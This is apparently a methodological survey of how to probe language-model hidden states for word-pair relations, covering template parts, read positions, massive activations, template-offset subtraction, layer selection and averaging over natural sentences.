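Replacing "The" with "In the" raised the last-letter score, and putting the question first then raised it further, by about half as much. Acharya and colleagues conclude that a question before the word has no measurable effect beyond that of an arbitrary change of prefix. The last-letter result did not meet the criteria they had set in advance, with an increase in only 11 of 16 models.

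They summarize the effect of the new prefix as 0.02 to 0.05, which is small next to signals of 0.13 to 0.51 at the word. But the effect was in that lower range only for the last letter and the most frequent letter. It was close to zero for the first letter and 0.063 for word length, many times the original word-length signal of 0.003. Someone who had tried only the longer prefix might have reported that these models represent word length at the word. Word length also fits their conclusion less well than the other properties do, since putting the question first added another 0.089 and increased the signal in all 16 models. However, that comparison also changes the prefix, so it cannot prove that the question caused the increase.

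Relations between words could well be more sensitive to the prefix than spelling is. About 73% of the last-letter signal was already in the word's vector before the first layer, where context cannot alter it. The initial vectors of dog and animal do not depend on each other, so the model has to build any information about their relation in later layers, where the prefix also has its effect. Until someone measures the prefix's effect on word pairs, a difference of a few points between two templates with different prefixes is weak evidence of anything other than that effect.

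### The infix

In a causal model, the infix (the text between the two words) is the last fixed text that can affect the second word's state. Since it comes after the first word, it can also change what the model carries over from the first word to the second. There is little direct evidence on how large this effect is for word pairs.

The nearest evidence comes from *PromptBERT* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022), which looked for a good way to turn a sentence into a single vector. It put each sentence into a template that ended in a blank and used BERT's hidden state at the blank as the vector. It then compared the similarity of two sentences' vectors with people's judgments of how similar the sentences were. The words between the sentence and the blank are in the position of an infix, and the blank is in the second slot. The table gives the rank correlation with the human judgments, multiplied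 by 100, for each template the paper lists, where X is the sentence.

| Template | Part changed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| X ___. | None | 39.34 |
| X is ___. | Infix | 47.26 |
| X mean ___. | Infix | 53.94 |
| X means ___. | Infix | 63.56 |
| This X means ___. | Prefix | 64.19 |
| This sentence of X means ___. | Prefix | 68.97 |
| This sentence of "X" means ___. | Quotation marks | 70.19 |
| This sentence: "X" means ___. | Prefix | 73.44 |

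A single word between the sentence and the blank raised the correlation by 24 points, and the text around the sentence added another 10. Even the "s" in "means" added almost 10 points. But these figures aren't a fair comparison of infix and prefix, because Jiang and colleagues chose the best infix before trying prefixes with it. A good prefix might have raised the correlation more without the infix, when there was more room for improvement.

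The result also depends on the blank. BERT has to predict a word there, and "means" makes it more likely to predict one that sums up the sentence. In a word-pair template, the second slot already contains a word, and the researcher does not want the infix to steer the model towards one relation. Cosine similarity also uses the whole vector, whereas a trained probe can ignore the parts that do not help. It would therefore be a mistake to expect differences of 24 points from changing "and" to "or", but the infix should be chosen as carefully as the prefix.

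### The suffix

A suffix matters in a causal model only if the researcher reads one of its tokens. Many studies read the sentence's last token because it can draw on the whole sentence. Acharya and colleagues measured how much information about a word survives at that token. The first column of scores uses the better of two readings of the word, its last token or the average of its tokens. All scores are again differences from the word-only baseline.

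| Property | The word, neutral sentence | Final token, neutral sentence | Final token, question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 0.508 | 0.436 | 0.537 |
| Last letter | 0.314 | 0.115 | 0.356 |
| Most frequent letter | 0.165 | 0.084 | 0.283 |
| Word length | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.193 |

The last-letter signal fell by almost two thirds by the end of the neutral sentence. The question restored it, although part of the difference may be due to distance, since the question ends right after the word and the neutral sentence continues for several tokens. But distance is the same for all models, while the effect of the question grew with model size. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the last-letter signal was weaker at the final token of the question than at the word itself (0.257 against 0.307), but in Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, it was stronger (0.434 against 0.344). The effect grew with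 model size only in the later layers.

Acharya and colleagues also tried a text that prompts for an answer without naming a property: *Consider the word "cat". The answer is*. Its final token kept 47% of the last-letter signal found under the question, compared with 32% for the neutral sentence. For word length, the shares were 44% and 15%. Asking about the wrong property of the same word added little to the last-letter signal. About 70% of the question's effect on that signal required asking for the last letter itself.

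The final token therefore reflects the continuation the text calls for as well as what the model represents about the word. A template ending in "The relation between them is" may lead a large model to work out a relation it would not otherwise represent, at least not in a form a linear probe can read. This is legitimate to study, but the result should not be compared with one from "Consider A and B together" as if the two templates measured the same thing.

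Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, report what looks like an even clearer drawback of placing text after a word. They trained probes on four causal models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, to predict from the last token of the prompt how concrete people had rated nouns on a scale from 1 to 5. When the noun was the last word, predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.98. When other tokens followed it, the correlation fell to about 0.80 ± 0.10.

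The 0.98 is probably too high. It matches Ghosh and Jiang's result for a prompt that contains only a request for a rating and the noun. They ran this prompt for the nouns in 25,000 Wikipedia sentences, but these contain only 15,853 different nouns, and one noun can occur in up to 20 sentences. Every repetition of a noun gives the same prompt, the same hidden state and the same rating. Ghosh and Jiang describe a ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the items into ten folds and tests the probe on each fold after training it on the other nine. They do not mention keeping repetitions of a noun in the same fold. If they assigned items to the folds at random, between about 39% and 66% of the test items had an exact copy in the training data, depending on how the repetitions were distributed across the nouns. Their probe was a network with three hidden layers, which makes memorizing such copies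 easier.

The comparison may also mix two changes. Ghosh and Jiang's main prompt gives the noun's Wikipedia sentence first and still ends with the noun, and its correlations were only 0.82 to 0.92. They do not print the prompts that scored about 0.80, but if those also included a sentence, the main prompt is the fairer comparison and most of the gap disappears. Acharya and colleagues, who kept every word in a single fold, provide better evidence for expecting a loss.

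Text after a word can sometimes help. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the publication dates of newspaper headlines better from a full stop added at the end than from the headline's last token. The full stop adds no information about the date, and both tokens can draw on the entire headline, so the model must have put the same information into a more readable form at the full stop. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that full stops contain a summary of the sentence. Similarly, Klafka and Ettinger found that in the first GPT, the verb and object encoded more about the subject's animacy than the subject itself did.

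A plausible reading is that a token right after the words can help, because it gives the model a place to combine them, while several words on another subject tend to displace the information. No one has tested this on word pairs. In a causal model, the researcher can at least compare the state at the second word with the state at the token after it, since a single run yields both.

### Position in BERT

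A word's place in the input affects its state in BERT, even when the wording stays the same. *What do you mean, BERT?* (Mickus, Paperno and colleagues, 2019) examined one source of this effect. BERT accepts two sentences at once and adds one learned vector to every token of the first sentence and another to every token of the second. These segment vectors mark which sentence a token belongs to.

The segment vector does not disappear in later layers, because each step in the network adds its result to its input and then rescales the sum. Mickus and colleagues showed that the final hidden state of a token can be written as

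h = r + (g₁ ⊙ g₂ ⊙ … ⊙ g_L) / (σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σ_L) ⊙ seg

where seg is the segment vector and r is everything else. The g are learned scaling vectors, the σ are the standard deviations that the rescaling divides by, L is the number of steps, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number.

To see whether the rest of the network cancels this shift, they ran pairs of consecutive sentences from books through the larger BERT model. They grouped each word's vectors by whether the word was in the first or second sentence. The vectors were closer to their own group's average than to the other group's, a medium-sized difference (Cohen's d of −0.527). The difference was smaller for very common words.

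The shift can make results worse in practice. Mickus and colleagues used BERT's vectors to judge how similar two sentences are. On one dataset, the correlation with human ratings was 0.37 when both sentences were in one input and 0.59 when each sentence had its own input. A word-pair study can avoid the problem by putting both words in one sentence and giving BERT only that sentence. Entering A as the first segment and B as the second would add different vectors to the two words.

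This experiment does not measure the effect of a word's position in a sentence. Mickus and colleagues note that BERT's position vectors should persist in the same way and may have contributed to their result. If so, the states at A and B differ partly because A comes first. In one template with constant token counts, that difference is much the same for every pair, so a probe can adjust to it. The difference matters more when a researcher compares the two states directly, for example by cosine similarity, or applies a trained probe to a template with a longer prefix.

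### A design with eight templates

No published study appears to vary the prefix, infix and suffix of a word-pair template separately. Ushio and colleagues came close when they let a program choose the template's words. They tried all eight combinations of a prefix of eight or nine tokens, an infix of one or two, and a suffix of one or two, but they used these only to find the best setting and did not report what each part contributed.

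A study that did so could start from one template and remove its parts in every combination.

| Prefix | Infix | Suffix | Filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | dog animal |
| Yes | No | No | Consider dog animal |
| No | Yes | No | dog and animal |
| No | No | Yes | dog animal together |
| Yes | Yes | No | Consider dog and animal |
| Yes | No | Yes | Consider dog animal together |
| No | Yes | Yes | dog and animal together |
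| Yes | Yes | Yes | Consider dog and animal together |

The researcher trains and tests a separate probe for each template, with the same word pairs in the same folds. Let y(p, i, s) be the probe's accuracy, where each letter is 1 if that part is present and 0 if it is absent. The effect of the prefix is the average difference it makes across the four combinations of the other parts:

prefix effect = ¼ Σ [y(1, i, s) − y(0, i, s)], summed over i and s

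The infix and suffix effects have the same form. The design also gives interactions, which tell whether one part's effect depends on another:

prefix–infix interaction = ½ Σ {[y(1, 1, s) − y(0, 1, s)] − [y(1, 0, s) − y(0, 0, s)]}, summed over s

Suppose a probe on the second word in a causal model scores 0.70 with neither prefix nor infix, 0.74 with the prefix, 0.78 with the infix and 0.80 with both. The prefix effect is (0.04 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.03, and the infix effect is (0.08 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.07. The interaction is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02, so the prefix helps less when the infix is present. The suffix is left out because it cannot change the second word's state in a causal model. At many read positions, a causal model therefore needs fewer than eight templates.

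| Read position | Different conditions in a causal model | Different conditions in a bidirectional model |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 2 (with or without the prefix) | 8 |
| Second word | 4 (prefix and infix) | 8 |
| Last token | 8 | 8 |

All eight templates are still worth running in a causal model, because the redundant ones can reveal errors in the code. Two templates that differ only in the suffix must give the same hidden state at the second word, apart from rounding errors. A larger difference means the program is reading the wrong token. Acharya and colleagues made this mistake with Gemma 2. Its tokenizer pads short texts in a batch on the left, but their code was written for padding on the right. They noticed only because the larger Gemma model scored 10% on first letters in these batches and 100% when it answered freely.

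The suffix effect at the last token needs a more cautious interpretation, because adding the suffix changes that token from the second word to "together". It therefore compares two kinds of token as well as two templates.

Removing a part removes its meaning, but it also shortens the sentence, shifts the words to earlier positions and often leaves the text ungrammatical. Without the prefix, the first word also loses the space before it, which changes its token in many models. All eight templates start with a beginning-of-text marker, so the word is never the first token, which has unusual hidden states in models such as GPT-2.

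A second round can separate the effect of each part's meaning from that of its length by replacing the part with unrelated text of the same number of tokens. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) applies this method to book passages that models have memorized. The models had to fill a gap in a passage after the text before the gap, the text after it or both had been replaced with equally long extracts from other books. Replacing the text before the gap reduced recall much more than replacing the text after it. For word pairs, "Tuesday" could replace "Consider" if both are single tokens in the model under study.

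Researchers should test each part with more than one wording. The change from "The" to "In the" moved some of Acharya and colleagues' scores by 0.04 or more, so a prefix effect of that size might come from the word "Consider" rather than from having a prefix. Repeating the design with, say, five prefixes, infixes and suffixes would show how much the effects vary with the wording. They should also calculate the effects separately for each relation, since an infix that helps antonyms and hurts synonyms could have an average effect of zero.

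The number of test pairs limits how small an effect the study can detect. An accuracy of 0.80 on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.013. Differences between the eight templates usually have a smaller standard error, because all the templates use the same pairs, and resampling the pairs gives an estimate of it. Computing time is hardly an obstacle, since eight templates and 5,000 pairs, the number Diera and Scherp used, make 40,000 sentences of two to five words for each model.

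## Which hidden states to read, and how to remove the template's share

A probe normally takes a single vector, so the researcher must choose which position and layer to read, and whether to subtract the part of the vector that comes from the template. In the table, h(A) and h(B) are the hidden states at the last token of each word.

| Read position | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
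| Second word, h(B) | The second word and whatever the model has carried over from the first | Much of the first word |
| Both words, joined end to end | Both states and the order of the words | Nothing from either state, but the vector is twice as long |
| Difference, h(B) − h(A) | How the states differ, and in which direction | What the two states share |
| Final token | The model's state after the whole sentence | Details that the model no longer needs there |
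| Mean pooling | Something from every token | Which token contributed what, and so part of the word order |

### One word's state or both

In a causal model, only the last token of a multi-token word can draw on the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) tested what that token's hidden state contains by splitting single-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". From layer 8 on, the state at the last token often matched the original word, and accuracy peaked above 80% at layer 15.

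In a causal model, h(B) can reflect both words, but a probe that reads it may still succeed just by recognizing "animal" as a category name. Adding h(A) does not solve this. On the joined vector, a linear probe computes

score(A, B) = w₁ · h(A) + w₂ · h(B) + b

Suppose that each word had one fixed vector, as in word2vec. Then

score(dog, animal) + score(rose, flower) = score(dog, flower) + score(rose, animal)

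because both sides add up the same terms. No choice of weights can make the two true pairs positive and the two false pairs negative. *Relations such as Hypernymy* (2016) describes a 2015 analysis of five datasets in which classifiers failed in this way. Whether they used joined vectors or differences, they learned how typical the second word was as a general term, and ignored whether it fitted the first.

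This equation may not limit a probe on hidden states from a shared sentence, because h(B) depends on A, but that helps only if the model has already compared the two words. *Lost in Context?* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) tested whether probes could tell from the joined states of two words, which could come from different sentences, if the words had the same sense. With BERT, a linear probe reached 63%, while a small network with one hidden layer reached 86%. The states evidently contained the senses, but a weighted sum could not compare them. A linear probe can also be given the number-by-number product of the two vectors, which Ushio and colleagues note has improved relation classification. With either the hidden layer or the product, though, the probe may be doing the comparison instead of the model.

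A linear probe on the difference h(B) − h(A) is a special case of a linear probe on the joined vector, with w₁ = −w₂. A probe on joined vectors can therefore separate any relation that a probe on differences can, but the reverse does not hold, as *Modeling Semantic Relatedness using Global Relation Vectors* (2017) points out. However, a probe on differences needs only half as many weights, and taking the difference cancels anything the template adds equally to both words.

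Differences are a poor choice for symmetric relations. With fixed vectors, swapping the words reverses the sign of the difference d, so happy/sad scores w · d + b and sad/happy scores −w · d + b. Both scores can be positive only if b is positive, but rejecting both dog/table and table/dog requires a negative b. Hidden states do not reverse exactly when the words swap places, so a probe trained on their differences is less constrained. Unrelated pairs are a problem for differences in general. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) reports very high accuracy for differences of fixed vectors when every pair belonged to a known relation, but poor results when random pairs were added to the test.

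### The final token or the average

An average of hidden states can preserve some information about word order, unlike an average of fixed word vectors. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compared pooled vectors before and after shuffling a text's words. The cosine similarity was 0.72 for BERT, and the pooled vectors of GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed less.

Wang and Zhang found that even randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 in GPT-2's last layer, compared with 0.80 in RoBERTa and 0.47 in BERT. High cosine similarity between GPT-2 vectors is therefore not evidence that the model is less sensitive to order.

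In a causal model, mean pooling also includes the states before the second word, which cannot contain the relation between the two words. In "Consider dog and animal together", three of the five states come before "animal". *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) found that pooling was no better than reading the last position, and gives a similar reason.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared last-token reading with mean pooling on causal models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). For judging whether an answer was true, the last token scored 0.957 to 0.969, and mean pooling scored 0.007 to 0.016 lower. For judging whether a review was positive, mean pooling scored 0.006 to 0.015 higher, but these gains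 were not significant after correction for multiple tests. They suggest that averaging does no harm there because sentiment is spread over the whole review. The relation between two words is not spread out like this, which favours reading at or just after the second word.

The final token's state can also retain the individual words. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that probes identified a sentence's subject, verb and object with high accuracy from the last layer's state at the full stop. However, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found a weaker signal in last-token states than in averaged or joined ones. They measured similarity between sentences without training a probe, so the best position may differ between probing and measuring similarity.

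### The arithmetic of a shared template

Suppose that mean pooling gives two word pairs the vectors u = c + p and v = c + q. The common part c comes from the template and has length 10. The pair-specific parts p and q have length 2 and are at right angles to c and to each other, so the pairs themselves have nothing in common. Then

u · v = c · c + c · q + p · c + p · q = 100 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 100

|u|² = |v|² = 10² + 2² = 104

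cos(u, v) = 100 / 104 ≈ 0.96

The two unrelated pairs look almost identical. Even if p and q pointed in opposite directions, the cosine would be 96/104, or about 0.92. Subtracting c leaves only p and q, whose cosine is 0.

In practice, the researcher has to estimate c by averaging the vectors of many pairs in the same template. Two pairs are far too few, because their average is c + (p + q)/2, and subtracting it leaves (p − q)/2 and (q − p)/2, which have a cosine of −1. With N pairs whose specific parts are all of equal length and at right angles to each other, the cosine after subtraction is −1/(N − 1), which is negligible for 1,000 pairs. The average also includes anything that all the pairs share, such as being nouns, so subtracting it removes that too.

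*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) uses a related correction. Before computing cosines, it rescales each number in the hidden states by that number's mean and standard deviation over a large set of corpus sentences. This keeps a few very large numbers from dominating the cosines, but it does not remove a template's share, because the corpus sentences do not use the template.

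### When the offset matters to a probe

A linear probe's constant b absorbs the offset from a single template, so the researcher can skip the subtraction, but one constant cannot compensate for several different offsets. Suppose a probe trained on one template gives hypernym pairs a score of +1 and unrelated pairs −1. If a second template adds 3 to every score, the scores become 4 and 2, and the probe labels all the pairs hypernyms. Subtracting each template's average fixes this, provided both averages come from the same pairs. If the second average came only from hypernym pairs, the subtraction would also remove what distinguishes them from unrelated pairs.

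Another solution is to train the probe on both templates together, so that it can learn weights at right angles to the difference between their offsets. But the probe then can't use any information about the relation that lies along that difference.

Subtracting averages removes only what a template does to all pairs alike. A hidden state can be written as

h(T, pair) = μ + t(T) + r(pair) + x(T, pair)

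where μ is the overall average, t(T) is the template's average deviation from it, r(pair) is the pair's average deviation across templates, and x is the interaction, which is whatever remains. Within each template, r and x average to zero over the pairs. The template's average is therefore μ + t(T), and subtracting it leaves r(pair) + x(T, pair). The interaction is still there.

The next table shows this for a single number in the hidden state, with invented values.

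| Template | Antonym pair | Unrelated pair | Template's average | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider A and B together | 9 | 5 | 7 | +2 and −2 |
| The word A relates to B | 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 and −1 |

Both templates now average 0, but the antonym pair still stands out twice as far in the first template as in the second, perhaps because of the word "and". *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures an interaction by its share of the explained variance. Here, the squared deviations add up to 16 for the template, 9 for the pair and 1 for the interaction, so the interaction's share is 1/26, or about 4%. The subtraction removes the template's 16, which raises the share to 1/10. This second figure is more useful for a probing study because a large template effect can make the interaction look negligible.

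The same method can separate what each word contributes by itself from the effect of combining them. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) divides final-token states into an average, a term for each variable in the prompt and the interactions between variables. For word pairs, the interaction is the part that neither word contributes by itself. Calculating it exactly requires running every first word with every second word.

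### Words in first position

In many causal models, a few numbers in the first token's hidden state become hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. Researchers call these massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put tokens from the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so later in a text.

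The first token can attend only to itself, so attention amounts to multiplying it by a fixed matrix. This pushes almost any first token towards the same direction, and an early layer produces enormous values in response. Like BERT's segment vectors, these values persist until a layer near the end cancels them. In Llama 2 7B, they last from the second of the 32 layers to the 31st, a range that includes the layers researchers are most likely to probe.

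Once the massive values have appeared, the first-token states of different words have cosine similarities close to 1. The smaller values can still differ from word to word, so a probe may recover something if the researcher first rescales each number separately. The model instead rescales the whole state to a standard length before each attention step, which shrinks the smaller values to almost nothing. If the input is just "dog animal", the state at "animal" therefore probably receives little information about "dog" after the first few layers.

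The problem also affects mean pooling. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the length of the first token's state rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in models such as Pythia and Gemma. In a mean over six tokens, if the first state has length 10,000 and the other five have length 10, the first contributes 1,667 and the others together contribute at most 8.3.

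The simplest remedy is to put a beginning-of-text marker or a prefix before the first word. Some tokenizers, including GPT-2's, do not add the marker by default. Researchers should also leave the first token out of any average. Acevedo and colleagues instead clip extreme values at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations too, so researchers who read a final full stop in a middle layer should check the length of its hidden-state vector.

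Some newer model designs largely avoid the problem. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the largest value in a small Qwen model was 17,536, on the first token, but only 378 in a version with gated attention, which scales the output of attention depending on the input. In models they trained themselves, Sun and colleagues changed where the model rescales its states, which reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 92 without making the models worse at predicting text.

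BERT also represents first words less distinctly. Wang and Zhang used the cosine similarity of its states to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy was 67.9% in general but only 53.5% when the word came first in both. Adding "She said:" raised first-word accuracy to 59.2%, and putting the sentences in quotation marks raised it to 61.9%. A template that starts with one of the paired words, such as "A and B are connected", is therefore a risk in both kinds of model.

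### Removing the average of a grammatical pattern

Acevedo and colleagues applied averaging to sentences that share a grammatical pattern but not their words. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars" have the same sequence of parts of speech. Their dataset contained 2,098 sentences in 96 such patterns, which they ran through DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. For each sentence vector X, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same pattern to get S, and then removed the projection of X on S:

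X → X − (X · S / |S|²) S

The result is at right angles to S. A linear probe identified a sentence's pattern with 85% accuracy before the removal and 10% after it. Removing the average of a different pattern lowered the accuracy only to 81%. The meaning seemed to survive, since the share of sentences whose own paraphrase was among the three most similar rose from 85% to 90%.

However, Acevedo and colleagues trained the probe on unaltered sentences and tested it on altered ones. The drop to 10% means this probe relied on S, but a probe trained on altered vectors might still find the pattern. Their other measure of meaning, which compares the nearest neighbours of sentences with those of their paraphrases, also fell noticeably after the removal.

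They removed projections because plain subtraction can create false similarity. Subtracting the vector of a Spanish translation from both a sentence and its paraphrase made the two much more similar, even in early layers, where the translation had almost nothing in common with either. The subtraction had added the same component to both, and this component differed from one sentence-paraphrase pair to the next.

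This cannot happen with a single template, because subtracting the same vector from every pair leaves the distances between pairs unchanged. With several templates, it can happen if one template's average is inaccurate, because all the pairs in that template then share the error. Projection also removes any pair-specific information that lies along the average, so for fixed templates, subtracting an average over many pairs is usually better.

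### Word arithmetic after a shared prefix

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) looked for relations in the differences between the hidden states of separately processed words. They ran place names through Llama-2-7b after the prefix "She travelled to" and read the state at each name's last token. They then checked whether Athens − Greece + China was closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. If the prefix adds the same vector c to every state, the sum contains c − c + c = c and Beijing's state also contains c, so c does not affect the distance between them.

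Raw hidden states gave the right answer 47% of the time. Feucht and colleagues suspected that information unrelated to meaning, such as spelling, was interfering. Earlier work had identified attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, that copy the meanings of earlier words, and others that copy exact tokens. A head's effect on a hidden state depends on two matrices, V for what it reads and O for what it writes. Feucht and colleagues added up the products for 80 meaning-copying heads,

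L = Σ O V

and multiplied every hidden state by L before doing the arithmetic. Accuracy rose to 80%. The corresponding matrix for token-copying heads worked better for changes in word form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

Feucht and colleagues describe these matrices as giving access to a concept subspace and a token subspace, which are smaller sets of directions within the hidden state. L uses all 4,096 dimensions, so it is not strictly a projection onto a subspace. But keeping only its 256 strongest directions did not reduce accuracy, so most of the hidden state is unnecessary for these analogies. A probe can learn which directions to ignore, but with few training pairs, filtering the hidden state this way could reduce overfitting.

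Removing the prefix sharply lowered accuracy for currencies, perhaps because a word like "real" is hard to recognize as money by itself, but slightly raised it for the capitals of common countries. The method is unsuitable for opposites, as Feucht and colleagues note, because possible − impossible would have to equal impossible − possible. It also cannot show whether the model relates the two words when they appear together, because it never puts them in the same input.

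### Choosing the layer

The last layer is a poor default. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2 to 16% on average and was often near the middle. The exact choice may matter little, since Sadeghi and Becker found that AUROC varied by at most 0.04 among the layers they tested from three eighths of the way through the model onward.

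Skean and colleagues also propose ways to assess layers without labelled data, such as measuring how widely a text's hidden states spread over different directions. In causal models, this spread drops sharply in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced much of the drop to the first token, and the drop disappeared in Llama 3 8B when they prevented that token's massive activation. The measure may therefore reflect the first token more than the word pair, so labelled pairs are a safer way to choose a layer.

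Choosing the layer with the highest test score makes the result look better than it is. If the true accuracy is 0.80 at all 32 layers and the test has 200 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 0.028. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.86 on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still favours models or templates for which more layers were tried.

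To avoid this, the researcher can divide the word pairs into three parts, train a probe for every layer on the first, choose the layer on the second and report only that layer's score on the third. Fixing the layer in advance also works. Sadeghi and Becker fixed theirs at about 44% of each model's depth. They then chose the best layer on one held-out set and compared the two layers on another, where the fixed layer scored within 0.006 AUROC of the chosen one. The researcher should also choose the read position on the second part, because five positions at 32 layers give 160 combinations, any of which could score well by chance.

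## One template, several templates or natural sentences

A researcher can give a model a word by itself, put the word in a template, or run it in many natural contexts and average the results. Let h(w, c) be the hidden state of word w in context c at some layer, averaged over the word's tokens if it has several. The three vectors are then

isolated(w) = h(w, no context)

templated(w) = h(w, T)

averaged(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(w, cᵢ)

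where T is the template and c₁ to cₙ are natural sentences that contain w. In natural sentences it matters that h covers only the word's own tokens. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026), which averages each word over up to 30 excerpts from a corpus of child language, reads only those tokens because mean pooling would mix in the topic of each excerpt.

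For a word pair, h(A, B, c) replaces h(w, c), and each natural sentence normally has to contain both words. Most of the evidence on natural contexts comes from single words, where this difficulty does not arise.

### Fifty web sentences against one question

The largest comparison of the three methods is by Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*. They tried to predict 58 features of words, such as how concrete or pleasant a word is, at what age people learn it and how fast they recognize it. Most of the features come from ratings or reaction times. The rest, including word frequency, come from corpora. The study covered 9,966 words, five bidirectional models with up to 570 million parameters, and five causal models with 14 to 32 billion.

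The template was "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" For the averaged vectors, Tikhomirova and Wulff drew 50 random sentences per word from C4, a large collection of web text. They trained a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalizes large weights) for each combination of feature, model, layer and method. Each regression used 4,000 randomly chosen words with five-fold cross-validation, and they repeated the procedure ten times.

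Their main measure was selectivity, a probe's score on the real labels minus its score on randomly assigned labels:

selectivity = R²(real) − R²(random)

R² is the share of the variance in a feature that the probe predicts for words it was not trained on. It is negative if the probe does worse than always guessing the average. With random labels, it ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. A probe with an R² of 0.40 on real labels and −0.20 on random ones has a selectivity of 0.60 (0.40 minus −0.20), which is easy to misread as 60% of the variance when the probe predicts only 40%.

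Giving the word any context, templated or natural, raised median selectivity by 0.112, with gains for all 58 features. Plain R² rose by 0.106, so the correction for random labels explains almost none of the gain. Averaged vectors did consistently better than templated ones, but Tikhomirova and Wulff thought the margin might be too small to justify the extra computing.

The choice of method made about as much difference as the choice of model. If one paper reports scores for isolated vectors from one model and another reports scores for averaged vectors from a second model, comparing them doesn't show which model represents the feature better. The method also affected which layers seemed to hold the information. Isolated vectors had sharper peaks in later layers, while vectors from either kind of context kept 80 to 90% of their best selectivity through much of the network.

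Part of the penalty for isolated words may come from their position rather than their meaning. In a causal model, a word with nothing before it can be the first token, where massive activations make the representations of different words nearly the same. The tokenizer of Qwen3, one of the ten models, adds no beginning-of-text marker by default. If the study didn't add one either, some of the 0.112 difference comes from moving the word out of first position, and a meaningless prefix might have produced that part too.

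Averaging also suits these features because people gave most of the ratings to words shown without a sentence. The ratings therefore describe the word in general, and an average over 50 uses is a reasonable match for them. But the relation between two words often holds for only one sense of each, so the advantage of averaging may not carry over to word pairs.

### What the sentences cost

For 9,966 words, one template produces 9,966 sentences, while using 50 natural sentences from the web per word produces 498,300. The difference in tokens is larger because the template is only about nine tokens long. If the web sentences average 25 tokens, they total about 12.5 million tokens, almost 140 times the template's 90,000 or so.

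Running 12.5 million tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters still takes only around an hour on one data-centre GPU. The model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ in total. Finding enough clean sentences is harder, particularly for rare words.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) used the same question template and the same number of C4 sentences to study nouns in eight causal models. The researchers started from the 6,000 most frequent nouns in a corpus of film and television subtitles and kept the 5,000 most frequent for which they had 50 sentences. This excluded rarer nouns, which in a study of hypernyms would include many of the specific terms, such as "beagle". A template could still be used for those nouns because it works for any word in the dictionary.

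### How many sentences are enough

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) compared these methods on BERT in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*. They wanted one fixed vector per word, as in word2vec, and tested whether the similarity of two vectors matched people's ratings of how similar the words are. Averaged vectors matched the ratings much better than isolated ones. The table gives rank correlations with the ratings for a general set of 999 word pairs, two thirds of them nouns, and for a set of 3,500 verb pairs. The model is the 12-layer BERT, and the best layer is in parentheses.

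| Sentences in total | Average per word | General word pairs | Verb pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.457 (layer 1) | 0.304 (layer 1) |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.501 (layer 3) | 0.349 (layer 3) |
| 500,000 | 250 | 0.512 (layer 3) | 0.385 (layer 4) |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.513 (layer 3) | 0.395 (layer 4) |

Going from 5 to 50 sentences per word produced about three quarters of the total gain for the general pairs, but only half for the verbs. Perhaps verbs need more sentences because their meaning depends more on context. The best layer was also later when more sentences were used. Bommasani and colleagues explain that hidden states vary more in later layers, and a small sample does not average out this variation. A researcher who compares layers using five sentences per word may therefore pick an early layer only because it is less noisy.

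In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020), Vulić, Ponti and colleagues found much less benefit from large samples. They tested BERT models in six languages on five tasks, and 100 sentences per word were only marginally better than 10. In one task, matching English words with their Finnish translations, vectors for isolated words scored 0.486 and averages over 10 sentences scored 0.503. They also averaged these vectors over several layers, which may already have removed some of the variation that extra sentences would have reduced.

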